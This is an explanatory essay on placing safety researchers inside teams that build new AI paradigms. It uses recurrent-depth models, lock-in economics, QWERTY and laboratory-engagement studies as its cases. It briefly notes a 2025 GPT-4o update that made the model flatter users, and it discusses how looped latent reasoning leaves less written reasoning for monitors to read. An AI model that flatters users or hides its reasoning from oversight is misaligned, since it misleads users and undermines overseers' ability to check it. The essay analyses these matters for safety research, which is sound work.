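# Placing safety researchers in teams that develop new AI paradigms

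## What a new AI paradigm is and what it means to join the team that builds it

In AI research, a paradigm is a general recipe for building systems. It consists of an architecture, a training method and a source of data or feedback that many later systems share. A small team usually works out the recipe before most safety researchers, who study how AI systems might do harm and how to prevent it, know the details. Embedding is one way to change that. An embedded safety researcher works within the team that develops the system and can see its unfinished work. The host is usually a capabilities team, whose main task is to make AI systems able to do more. The researcher hopes to gain early access, which means knowing about the paradigm or using its models before the team has settled its main design choices or made them public.

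### What counts as a paradigm

A model is one product of a recipe, and a larger training run applies the same recipe with more data and computing power. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. Both were transformers, which process text through a series of layers, and OpenAI trained both to predict the next word, so someone who knew how to study GPT-2 knew roughly how to study GPT-3. A change of paradigm can make that knowledge obsolete, because much safety research assumes a particular recipe. For example, research on how to interrupt an AI agent safely often assumes that the agent learns by trial and reward.

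The definition requires that "many later systems share" a recipe, which nobody can observe until those systems exist. A researcher who joins a team early is therefore betting that its recipe will spread.

Chat models trained on human feedback are the most familiar example. After its first training, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, the developer asks people to compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made this method famous. The method hardly changed the architecture, but it changed the source of feedback and therefore the weak points. In any model built this way, training does not penalize errors that the human judges cannot spot.

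Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, added a chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. They kept the same architecture but changed how models are trained and run. Recurrent depth changes the architecture by passing data through the same layers several times, so the model does more of its reasoning before it produces any text.

### How a chain of thought extends a computation

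A transformer produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, the data pass once through the model's layers, and a current frontier model has around 100 of them, according to Astral Codex Ten. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains depth as how far a model can get in a single step. If a problem needs 250 layers of consecutive processing, a 100-layer model cannot finish it in one pass. But if the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from that result. The model can continue this way for as many passes as the problem needs, and may write hundreds of pages in the process.

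Developers adopted this technique because it made models more capable; Astral Codex Ten calls the benefit to safety a coincidence. Information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through the written token, which people can read. This greatly improves monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing. But as Hashim notes, the chain of thought is not a complete record of what happens inside the model, and when thousands of copies write millions of pages, other AI systems have to do the reading, and they make mistakes too.

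### What recurrent depth changes

Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of a model with four layers. The data loop through layers 2 and 3 three times before reaching layer 4. The path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the four layers give a depth of eight.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model on this plan with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It has three parts. A prelude $P$ turns the input $x$ into an internal representation $e$. A core block $R$ then updates a state $s$ over and over, and a coda $C$ turns the last state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. For $r$ rounds of the loop:

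$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state begins as random noise, and the core block receives $e$ afresh in every round, which keeps the loop stable. The prelude has two layers, the core four and the coda two, so the depth is $2 + 4r + 2$. With 32 rounds, eight real layers reach a depth of 132. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of rounds at random during training, so that whoever runs the model later can choose more rounds for a harder problem. Extra rounds raised its scores on reasoning benchmarks, in some cases dramatically, up to a computing load equal to that of a 50-billion-parameter model. (The 50 billion measures the computation spent. It does not mean that the answers were as good as such a model's.)

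Recurrent depth appeals to developers because, unlike a chain of thought, it doesn't need training on long worked demonstrations or a lot of room for text. Geiping and colleagues also hoped it would capture kinds of reasoning that people cannot easily put into words, but such reasoning is harder to monitor. Between rounds, their larger model holds 5,280 numbers for each token, where a chain of thought would have a sentence. These numbers are not wholly opaque, since Geiping and colleagues found regular patterns in how they changed, such as orbits when a prompt called for arithmetic, but the patterns fall far short of a readable statement of a plan.

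Loops are also a poor substitute for real layers, because a looped layer applies the same knowledge again while a new layer gives the model room for more. Astral Codex Ten asked Fable, an Anthropic model, to compare the two. Fable estimated that doubling the depth by looping gains about 0.03 of a model generation (GPT-4 to GPT-5, say), while doubling the real layers gains about 0.25. These are a language model's guesses, and they varied widely by type of task, so only the direction deserves any weight. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that every round adds a full pass through the shared block, and that in standard implementations the memory that holds earlier text grows with the number of rounds. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that performance typically peaks at some number of rounds and then falls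 sharply. This suggests that, as of mid-2026, recurrent depth was more likely to let models do more reasoning between written notes than to replace the notes.

In September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its model Astra. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it but replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Astral Codex Ten argues that monitoring depends on the amount of processing between one written token and the next, so 200 ordinary layers would hide as much as 100 layers looped twice. The argument seems sound as far as it goes, but it also means that the design's safety depends on the number of loops, $r$, which a later team could raise without adding layers.

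It is still unclear whether recurrent depth will count as a paradigm in the full sense. Geiping and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that it was "not currently the dominant paradigm", and that researchers had rediscovered the underlying idea in every decade. In most of those decades, a safety researcher who joined a recurrence team would have worked on an approach that did not become dominant.

### Four forms of placement

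"Joining the team" can mean quite different jobs. The table gives the usual terms of each; actual contracts vary.

| Form of placement | Who pays | Who sets the tasks | What the person sees | Who can remove the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full member of the capabilities team | The company | The head of the capabilities team | Whatever the team sees, failed experiments included | The company, by transfer or dismissal |
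| Liaison who stays in a safety team | The company | The head of the safety team | The meetings, documents and test models that the capabilities team shares | The company; the capabilities team can also just stop sharing |
| Temporary secondee | The home organisation, the host, or both | The host, within an agreed project | What the project requires, for a fixed term | Either organisation |
| Embedded evaluator | An outside employer, sometimes with the company's money | The outside employer, within a scope agreed with the company | Up to nearly what an employee sees, with exclusions | The employer, by recall; the company, by closing access |

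A safety researcher who joins as a full member sees the team's work most closely and has the least freedom. They hear why the team dropped an option, which is rarely written down, and can propose an alternative while the code is still easy to change. But their manager wants the system to work and judges them at least partly on whether it does.

The liaison reports to someone whose goal differs from the capabilities team's, which protects the liaison's freedom to choose which questions to ask. But the liaison can miss important information, because a capabilities team in a hurry may forget to invite them to a meeting where it is discussed.

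Secondees keep a job to return to. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has an arrangement with OpenAI that is close to secondment, although OpenAI counts it among its outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI to debug models during training runs and improve their alignment (how well the models do what they should). Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

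An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company for an outside body, with access close to an employee's. There were several such placements in autumn 2026, and their terms differed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has six people at Anthropic with company hardware and office space. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of models. Anthropic will, however, directly fund Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

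Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that model architecture remains off limits to METR's staff. Under a rule like that, an evaluator could work inside the company for months without learning whether the next model loops its layers. Embedding therefore does not guarantee early access, and a person who joins a team after it has fixed the architecture doesn't get it either. A company can also give early access without embedding anyone, by briefing an outsider on a design or lending out an unfinished model.

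### Favouring safer ways of building AI

The case for early placement borrows from differential technological development, the idea of holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make the world safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply the idea to AI in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, and mostly recommend speeding up useful applications, such as forecasting tools. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) turn to the underlying technology and introduce differential paradigm development, which means helping safer-looking AI research paradigms succeed.

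Forethought gives the example of two ways to build an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. A developer can train the whole agent end to end on results, or put ordinary software around a language model to divide up the task and pass text between the steps. Forethought prefers the second, "scaffolded" agent because people can inspect the text. A paradigm might also be safer in itself, for instance if its training puts no direct pressure on the system's top-level plans, or it might make some beneficial application easier, such as tracing where a claim came from.

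Forethought sees high leverage here because what people build later depends on the foundations they find, and paradigms differ a lot in transparency. It also lists serious doubts: which paradigm wins may be partly inevitable, rich companies often develop the dominant ones and competing with them is expensive, and pushing a paradigm forward may speed up AI as a whole more than work on a single application would. Forethought suggests the realistic aim may be to get a promising early paradigm enough investment for "a serious shot". Its suggested means include building systems within the paradigm, designing benchmarks that favour it, persuading other researchers, and subsidies or taxes.

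Placement fits differential paradigm development only partly, because that approach is mainly about choosing between recipes, and a researcher who joins a team has usually accepted its recipe. The researcher can still influence the details, such as how many rounds the loop runs or whether the team measures monitorability before it scales up. Those details could matter as much as the choice between recipes if later teams copy them along with the idea.

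Such influence has to be weighed against the risks that the researcher will come to share the host's assumptions, help make the system more capable sooner, or lose the freedom to speak. It may also be possible to have that influence from outside. *Introducing the AI Objectives Institute's Research* argues that organisations which do not scale up capabilities are well placed to explore alternative paradigms, because they are not locked into the current one. Recurrent depth gives that view some support. Geiping and colleagues, who worked at universities and public research institutes, released their code and training data about nineteen months before the report on Astra, so any safety researcher could have studied the recipe in that time. But outsiders could not learn from the paper that OpenAI would reportedly use recurrent depth, or how many rounds the company would choose.

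## Why early design choices become hard to change

A researcher gains something by joining a team early only if the team's early choices last. Many do not, but those that do become defaults that later work keeps unless someone makes the effort to change them. Changing them tends to get harder as more work depends on them.

### How a choice hardens

Suppose a team builds its language model from transformer layers, and its programmers spend months making the code fast. Any rival design then has to compete with that tuned code from the start. Even a modest change can run into this problem. For example, a team that wants recurrent depth must write new code or accept the extra memory use of loops in standard implementations.

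*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports, using figures from 2019, that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. This made economic sense only if people would keep using the chip for the same purpose for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for operations they expect to last, above all matrix multiplication, which is central to today's neural networks.

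Companies also collect data and choose benchmarks that fit the existing design. A company that has paid people to compare pairs of answers has data for methods that learn from comparisons, but the data may be of little use for other methods. If a benchmark scores only final answers, a team can give up readable reasoning without lowering its score. Staff learn the design's quirks and teach them to new colleagues, and customers write software that depends on the model's speed, price and style of output.

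The original design persists if each person in this sequence finds it easier to keep than to replace, even if none of them concludes that it was the best one.

### Increasing returns

In economics, a technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that small chance events can then lock an economy into a technology that isn't the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little to change this afterwards.

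An earlier working paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the mechanism. Two designs, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half of the adopters have a natural preference for A and half for B, and each chooses once and keeps the choice. For someone who prefers A, the payoffs are

$$\text{A: } a + r\,n_A, \qquad \text{B: } b + r\,n_B, \qquad a > b,$$

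where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the earlier adopters of each design and $r$ is what each of them adds to its value. This person gives up A and takes B once $n_B - n_A$ exceeds $(a-b)/r$. The people who prefer B have a threshold of the same kind. While the race is close, everyone follows their own taste, and A's lead rises or falls by one at random, as if someone were tossing a coin. Once either design is far enough ahead, everyone chooses the leader and the gap grows for good.

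Suppose each group abandons its own preference when the rival design is ten adopters ahead. Design A then wins half the time from a level start, three times in four if it is five adopters ahead, and always once it is ten ahead. A small subsidy moves the thresholds slightly, so it can affect the outcome while either design can still win, but not afterwards. Arthur also warns that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing design may drive out the leader instead. Two technologies can share a market, however, if wider adoption eventually stops adding benefits.

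### The urn

A simpler model shows how quickly the value of one extra adopter falls as adoption grows. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) illustrates increasing returns with a Pólya urn. Someone draws a ball at random from the urn, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same colour. If each ball stands for an adopter and each colour for a design, a newcomer is more likely to choose the design that already has more adopters.

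Let the urn hold $w$ balls for a safer design and $b$ for its rival. After one more draw, the expected share of the safer design is

$$\frac{w}{w+b}\cdot\frac{w+1}{w+b+1} + \frac{b}{w+b}\cdot\frac{w}{w+b+1} = \frac{w}{w+b}.$$

Each draw leaves the expected share unchanged, so the expected final share equals the starting share. With one ball on each side, that share is 1/2. Adding one ball for the safer design before the draws begin raises it to 2/3, a gain of about 17 percentage points. With fifty balls on each side, adding one raises it from 1/2 to 51/101, a gain of about half a point, so the extra ball has roughly 34 times as much effect when the urn holds only two balls.

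Chance matters more at the start. Suppose an urn holds balls of two colours, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a colour's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. With fifty of each at the start, the final share falls between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

Unlike Arthur's model, the urn model usually leaves both designs in use, though David notes that if the feedback is strong enough, one design's share is certain to approach 100 per cent. Both models leave out a lot. In the urn model, adopters consider only how many others have chosen each design, not its quality, and every adopter has equal influence. In AI, a company that many others copy can influence later choices far more than a group whose papers few people read.

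### The keyboard and its critics

David's main example of this happening in practice was the typewriter keyboard. In 1873 the arms maker Remington agreed to manufacture a typewriter designed by Christopher Latham Sholes, who had rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the typebars would jam less often. His layout was close to QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, some with a more sensible layout. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

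David attributes the persistence of Remington's keyboard layout to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and was taught on that layout. Employers had more use for a machine that trained typists could operate, and typists had more use for training on a machine that many employers owned. Each new user on either side made the system cheaper for the rest. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a new machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, even though the jamming that had shaped the layout was no longer a good reason to keep it.

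David called QWERTY "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard patented by August Dvorak supposedly repaid its cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior.

In the Navy report that the two economists examined in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75 per cent faster, and eighteen retrained on QWERTY became 28 per cent faster. But the report compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the keyboard's patent, had conducted the experiment himself, according to a professor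 who later ran a keyboard test for the US government.

That seriously weakens the Navy figures. Laboratory work also supports the critics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 article by Hossain and Morgan, who looked for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But the critics mostly dispute the claim that the worse keyboard won, which is separate from the claim that history decided the winner. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and search experiments to re-examine QWERTY's origins and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped its course.

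The case for early safety work requires only the claim about history and a reason to think that buyers won't correct the result. One such reason is that customers may not pay for monitorability. Even if markets reliably pick the product customers like best, that product could be a model whose reasoning is very hard to read. Liebowitz and Margolis do show that people abandon a standard when the gain is large enough, as in the move from DOS to Windows. A safe default that makes models much less capable therefore probably won't last, but one with only small drawbacks may well last, because nobody has a strong reason to remove it.

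### The hardware lottery

Hooker, then at Google, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an AI research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the algorithms they needed, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust a network's parameters. But the general-purpose processors of the time were badly suited to multiplying matrices, so nobody could train networks with many layers.

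In the 2000s researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games and animation, and found them much better for the job. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students generally had to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited the mainstream approach of reasoning with logical rules but were clumsy for neural networks. Anyone who preferred neural networks had to work in a lower-level language and build more of their own tools.

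Hooker worries that specialised chips make unusual ideas even harder to pursue. Her example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but performed far worse on chips tuned for matrix multiplication. This is weak evidence, because capsule networks might have disappointed on any chip. Hooker says it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

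*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the same worry to language models. Chips that suit transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. But *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design too. It advises them to write algorithms and software for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which also helps create a market for it.

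The hardware lottery can help or hurt safety, depending on whether a transparent design runs well on current chips. It offers little protection against recurrent depth, which reuses ordinary transformer layers and so mostly needs operations that those chips already perform well.

### What retraining can undo

In Arthur's model each adopter chooses once, and a typist who has learned a keyboard layout keeps it for years. But a company that develops frontier models trains new ones often and can choose again with each training run. Lock-in should therefore be weaker in AI than with keyboard layouts.

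Some recent choices were easy to reverse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and found that it made the model flatter users. OpenAI still had the earlier version, so it was able to restore it within days. Changing the number of rounds in Geiping and colleagues' looped model is also easy because it takes no retraining. If the 2026 report about Astra is right, OpenAI gave up the convention that data pass through each layer once. That presumably took a new training run, but a company already planning to train a new model would have paid for most of that run anyway.

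Other choices have lasted through generations of models. Geiping and colleagues' model has an unusual depth, but it still uses transformer layers and produces text one token at a time. Replacing either would mean rebuilding tools, tests and habits that many companies share. When OpenAI returned to an older version of GPT-4o, it likewise kept the general method of training chat models on people's preferences.

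Retraining a model replaces its parameters but not necessarily the code, chips, data, benchmarks or staff knowledge behind it, so a choice built into those is much more likely to survive. Suppose a safety researcher persuades the team to run no more than four loops. If the limit is one number in a settings file, a later team can raise it in an afternoon. But if the company's standard tests measure monitorability at every training run, and other teams rely on the results, removing that measurement takes more work and more people notice.

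### Collingridge's dilemma

So far the argument has assumed that the researcher can tell which design is safer. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, explained why this is hard early on, when it would help most. At that stage, he wrote, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling a technology (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the consequences are clear, control has become slow and expensive.

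*Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason why a technology is harder to change later. By then, groups with an interest in keeping it have formed around it. For an AI model, these might be the product managers whose launch depends on it and the customers who have built on it.

If a researcher in the urn model has no better than an even chance of telling which colour stands for the safer design, adding an extra ball early is as likely to do harm as good, so its expected benefit is zero. Because early choices have a large effect on the outcome, mistakes made at that stage also do more harm.

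Collingridge still saw value in acting early. His remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several options open, making a technology less sensitive to errors, and managing how it becomes entrenched. They also suggest that people can avoid big mistakes by drawing on what they know about similar decisions, before they know much about the technology itself. For example, a safety researcher knows that a design with less written reasoning gives observers less to read, even if the researcher can't predict how a looped model will misbehave at an untried scale. The researcher can therefore ask the team to keep a version with fewer rounds working until somebody has compared the two.

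A safety researcher who joins early should therefore try to keep the design choice open and arrange for the team to measure what matters before it commits. This requires much less knowledge than picking the safest design at the outset, which hardly anyone knows enough to do.

### Most candidates fail, and the next one may be hard to spot

Even a good design choice has no effect if nobody adopts the paradigm. By David's count, Sholes was the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. Someone advising one of the earlier fifty-one might have chosen the keyboard layout freely without affecting how people type today.

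Early leverage is worth much less when the new paradigm may never spread. In the urn with one ball on each side, an extra ball is worth 1/6. If only one candidate paradigm in twenty ever spreads, the expected gain falls to 1/120, or about 0.8 percentage points. That is still more than the half point gained by waiting until a paradigm has won and adding a ball to an urn with fifty on each side. If fewer than about one in thirty-four spreads, waiting is better. Nobody knows the rate, and it surely depends on the team. A project that a leading company has chosen for its next model has much better odds than a promising preprint. A paradigm that fails at first may also spread later, as neural networks did after a long wait.

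Waiting for a clear winner is also dangerous if Steven Byrnes is right. Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks language models will never lead to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects it to come from a different paradigm. His main evidence that such a paradigm exists is the human cortex, a learning system whose design fits in a fairly small genome and which nobody yet knows how to reproduce.

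Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results openly. He thinks their approach will attract little money or attention until it can do things that language models can't, and he argues that most of the difficult work will be over by then. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and that the paradigm would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most. He also expects training to need so little computing power that tens of thousands of groups could do it. If he is right, safety work would have to begin while the paradigm still looked unimportant.

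Byrnes's argument depends heavily on his view that language models will fall short, which he doesn't defend in detail, and on figures for time and computing power that are guesses. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that somebody could have made many years earlier, but offers exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. Critics point out that several newer architectures have matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. If so, a small group might find the breakthrough idea but would need a rich company's computers to make it matter.

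The two possibilities call for different placements. If scale is the deciding factor, the best time to join is when a leading company has taken up a published idea but not yet settled the details. People inside the company can recognize that moment fairly easily. On Byrnes's view, the relevant team may be a handful of academics, and a safety researcher would have to pick them out from many similar groups before their work impressed anyone else.

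## How a researcher inside the team changes a decision

A safety researcher who has joined the right team in time still has no influence until the team decides something differently because of them. To change a decision, the researcher has to notice the choice while it is still open, have enough standing for colleagues to listen, offer a practical alternative, and be present when the team chooses. Someone then has to write the result into shared code or procedure, or the next person to work on the design may undo it without noticing.

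### Where influence can fail

A team building a looped language model may never discuss how many rounds the loop should run. An engineer might copy last month's settings file, which specifies eight rounds, and start a training run. Two months later, everyone compares new runs with that one, and eight has become the default. A safety researcher who reads only the design documents will not find this choice. Sitting next to the engineer helps only if the researcher knows that the number matters for monitorability and thinks to ask about it.

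A researcher usually gains influence in a team by being useful. Engineers take an objection more seriously from someone who has fixed their evaluation code than from a newcomer. But earning that influence takes time, and the team settles some choices in the meantime. A researcher who spends months helping a team succeed may also come to judge its plans more leniently.

A warning alone won't change the team's decision, even from a respected colleague, because it doesn't give the team anything else to do. The researcher needs to offer an alternative that fits the schedule and the computing budget. Comparing four rounds with eight might take a day or two on a small model, but at full scale it might mean paying for the training run twice. The small test is therefore the affordable one, and the team can fairly object that large models don't always behave like small ones.

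Teams also make decisions outside meetings. If a training run fails at night, two engineers may agree in a chat thread to change the design so the run can restart. By the time a liaison from the safety team hears about the change, undoing it may waste three days of computing.

If the researcher wins the argument, a spoken agreement lasts about as long as the people who made it stay in their jobs. Code and routine tests can last longer, and they can also spread to other teams, as happened with training on human feedback, which safety researchers helped to develop.

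Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 70% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is then $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, or about one in six. If four steps instead have a 90% chance each, but the team has a practical alternative only 20% of the time, the overall chance is $0.9^4 \times 0.2 \approx 0.13$. Doubling the chance of finding a practical alternative doubles the overall chance to about 0.26, while making one of the other steps certain raises it only to about 0.15. A researcher who is already well liked by the team therefore gains little from becoming better liked if nobody has time to test their proposals.

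### Influencing research while it is under way

Social scientists and philosophers have deliberately tried this kind of influence in science laboratories. Much of their work is based on midstream modulation, which *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) introduced with nanotechnology in mind. The paper divides technology development into three overlapping stages. Funders and policymakers decide upstream what research to authorise, scientists and engineers decide midstream how to carry it out, and users decide downstream whether to adopt the results. Midstream modulation means altering research while it is under way, within its existing constraints, in light of wider social goals.

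Fisher and colleagues present this as a partial way out of Collingridge's dilemma. Researchers in the midstream know more about the technology than the funders did when they approved it, and can still change it more easily than a regulator could later.

Fisher and colleagues take the deliberately modest term "modulation" from Arie Rip, who studies how technologies develop. Rip argued that technologies have so much momentum that people trying to govern them can do little more than adjust what is already going on. Flipse et al. likewise describe the aim as broadening research decisions bit by bit, without radically changing the research. Fisher and colleagues also concede that there may be few chances to change a technology's direction, especially before design work begins, even if there are plenty of chances to make researchers more aware of what they are doing. This complicates the case for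 early placement, because a safety researcher who joins very early may have no concrete design to change.

Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR, turned the idea into a method. A visitor, usually from the social sciences or humanities, spends about twelve weeks with a laboratory and regularly discusses a coming decision with one of its researchers. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, describe the four parts of the protocol that guides the conversation:

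- Opportunity: a decision the researcher will soon have to make.
- Considerations: the factors that bear on it.
- Alternatives: the different ways to proceed.
- Outcomes: the most probable choice and what may follow from it.

The pair can move back and forth between the parts. The visitor asks questions but is not supposed to suggest values or answers. At the end, the researcher checks the visitor's notes and interpretation.

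Visitors sort what they hear into three phases. In de facto modulation, something affects the work without the researcher noticing, such as an unspoken assumption about the public. The modulation becomes reflexive when the researcher notices, and deliberate when the researcher changes something as a result. Yaddanapudi and colleagues recorded these sequences week by week, so they did not rely only on what people remembered at the end.

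### A choice of catalyst

Erik Fisher, one of the three people who proposed midstream modulation, developed the protocol during a 33-month study of an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado, Boulder. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) describes one decision made there, using the protocol's four parts. The decision concerned carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon grown using a metal catalyst.

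The researcher had a chance to find out whether nanotubes would grow inside a fibre. They considered the fibre's properties, its very small size and the experimental procedure, among other things. They didn't know whether the result would be useful, but saw no reason not to try. At first, the only catalyst they could think of was ferrocene, an iron compound that was messy to work with. Then ferrofluid, a liquid with magnetic particles suspended in it, came up as another possibility. The experiment with ferrocene failed, but the one with ferrofluid began to work.

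The change lasted long enough to shape a doctoral dissertation. Its August 2007 abstract reports nanotubes grown on quartz with ferrofluid as the catalyst, including inside tubes and fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres. The researcher also changed how the laboratory disposed of material, altered the experimental set-up and wrote safety rules. Fisher recorded greater awareness in three researchers at the laboratory, but recorded changes in environmental, health and safety practices in only one.

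Several steps that can block influence were easy here. The person answering the questions was also running the experiment, so nobody had to persuade someone else to change it. The alternative took little effort to try, and it made the experiment work, so the researcher had a reason to keep it whatever they thought about safety. But after the first catalyst failed, the researcher would probably have looked for another anyway. Fisher credits the discussions with saving the project, and that may be right, but nobody knows how soon the researcher would have thought of ferrofluid without them.

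Before the study, Fisher had found no sign that people in the laboratory discussed wider risks when they wrote proposals, designed experiments or reviewed each other's work. Some resisted discussing them at first, saying it wasn't their job or that others would decide. When he took part in a discussion of environmental, health and safety risks at Los Alamos National Laboratory, someone warned against going over to the "dark side" of science. People there also feared that voicing concerns would lead to unhelpful decisions from above. Engineers in a capabilities team could have the same fear when a safety researcher joins them, and may stop mentioning problems if they expect each one to lead to a review.

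### What thirty laboratory studies recorded

The STIR project was meant to test whether results like those from Boulder would appear elsewhere, in less time. The grant record, *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, lists an award of $543,030 from the US National Science Foundation for April 2009 to March 2014. The original plan was for ten doctoral students to study two laboratories each. In his final report to the foundation, Fisher counts 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. Each stay ideally lasted twelve weeks. The grant comes to about $18,000 per study, though it also paid for workshops and other expenses, and the students may have had other support.

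Fisher reports that laboratory researchers came to see their work differently in 93 per cent of the studies. The visitors documented more deliberation about values in 83 per cent and practical adjustments to procedures or research directions in 66 per cent. The visitors could choose whether to follow the protocol. They used it to structure their conversations frequently in 11 studies, infrequently in 11, and not at all in 8.

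| Use of the protocol | Studies | More deliberation recorded | Change in practice recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | Not given separately | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | Not given separately | 9 |
| Frequent and infrequent together | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Not used to structure conversations | 8 | 4 | 0 |

None of the eight studies without the protocol was among the twenty with changes. If those twenty had been distributed at random among the thirty studies, the chance of this would be about 1 in 130,000, so luck is a poor explanation. But no one assigned the protocol at random, so something else may explain the difference. A laboratory that lets a visitor question its staff every week is probably more open to suggestions than one that keeps putting the visitor off. Some visitors may also have started out less interested in changing practice.

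The protocol also makes changes easier to notice. A visitor who writes down a researcher's options every week can see when the researcher picks a new one. Without those notes, the visitor may miss an equally large change, which could explain some of the zeros. This problem affects the comparison between frequent and infrequent use less, but that comparison is also weak evidence. Only two of the 22 studies recorded no change in practice. Both involved infrequent use, which would happen by chance nearly one time in four.

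Similar laboratories with no visitor at all would have made a useful comparison, because scientists are always changing their procedures and twelve weeks of close observation will turn up some changes in any laboratory. The same people also asked the questions, watched for changes and judged whether the changes were connected with their questions. They checked their interpretations with participants and peers, which protects against some mistakes but can't show what the laboratory would have done without them.

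The changes varied a lot in importance. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a laboratory where several people began wearing lab coats again after a visitor, Daan Schuurbiers, asked about safety in a presentation. One of them had already been thinking about it but had expected raised eyebrows, and the presentation made it easier. In another study, a researcher was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stuck to plates during the wet cycle. Nothing stuck, so the researcher switched to the dry cycle, an option that had come up earlier in a protocol conversation, and got much more revealing results.

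A case about laboratory waste shows the limits of this kind of influence. One researcher dismissed a discussion of how the laboratory disposed of nanomaterials as pointless. Soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous. The group could change its own habits, but it couldn't settle that question without a rule that public authorities had not yet made.

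Fisher and Guston also describe how laboratory researchers came to notice their own decisions and how visitors gained standing in the laboratory. A laboratory director told one visitor, Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here," and visitors often heard something similar early on. Later, one of the people Conley worked with finished a protocol exercise and remarked that this really was a decision. Conley arrived knowing little genetics but learned to do polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, well enough to impress her hosts. Her skill earned their trust and let her ask harder questions. Another visitor took a graduate physics course taught by the director of her host laboratory.

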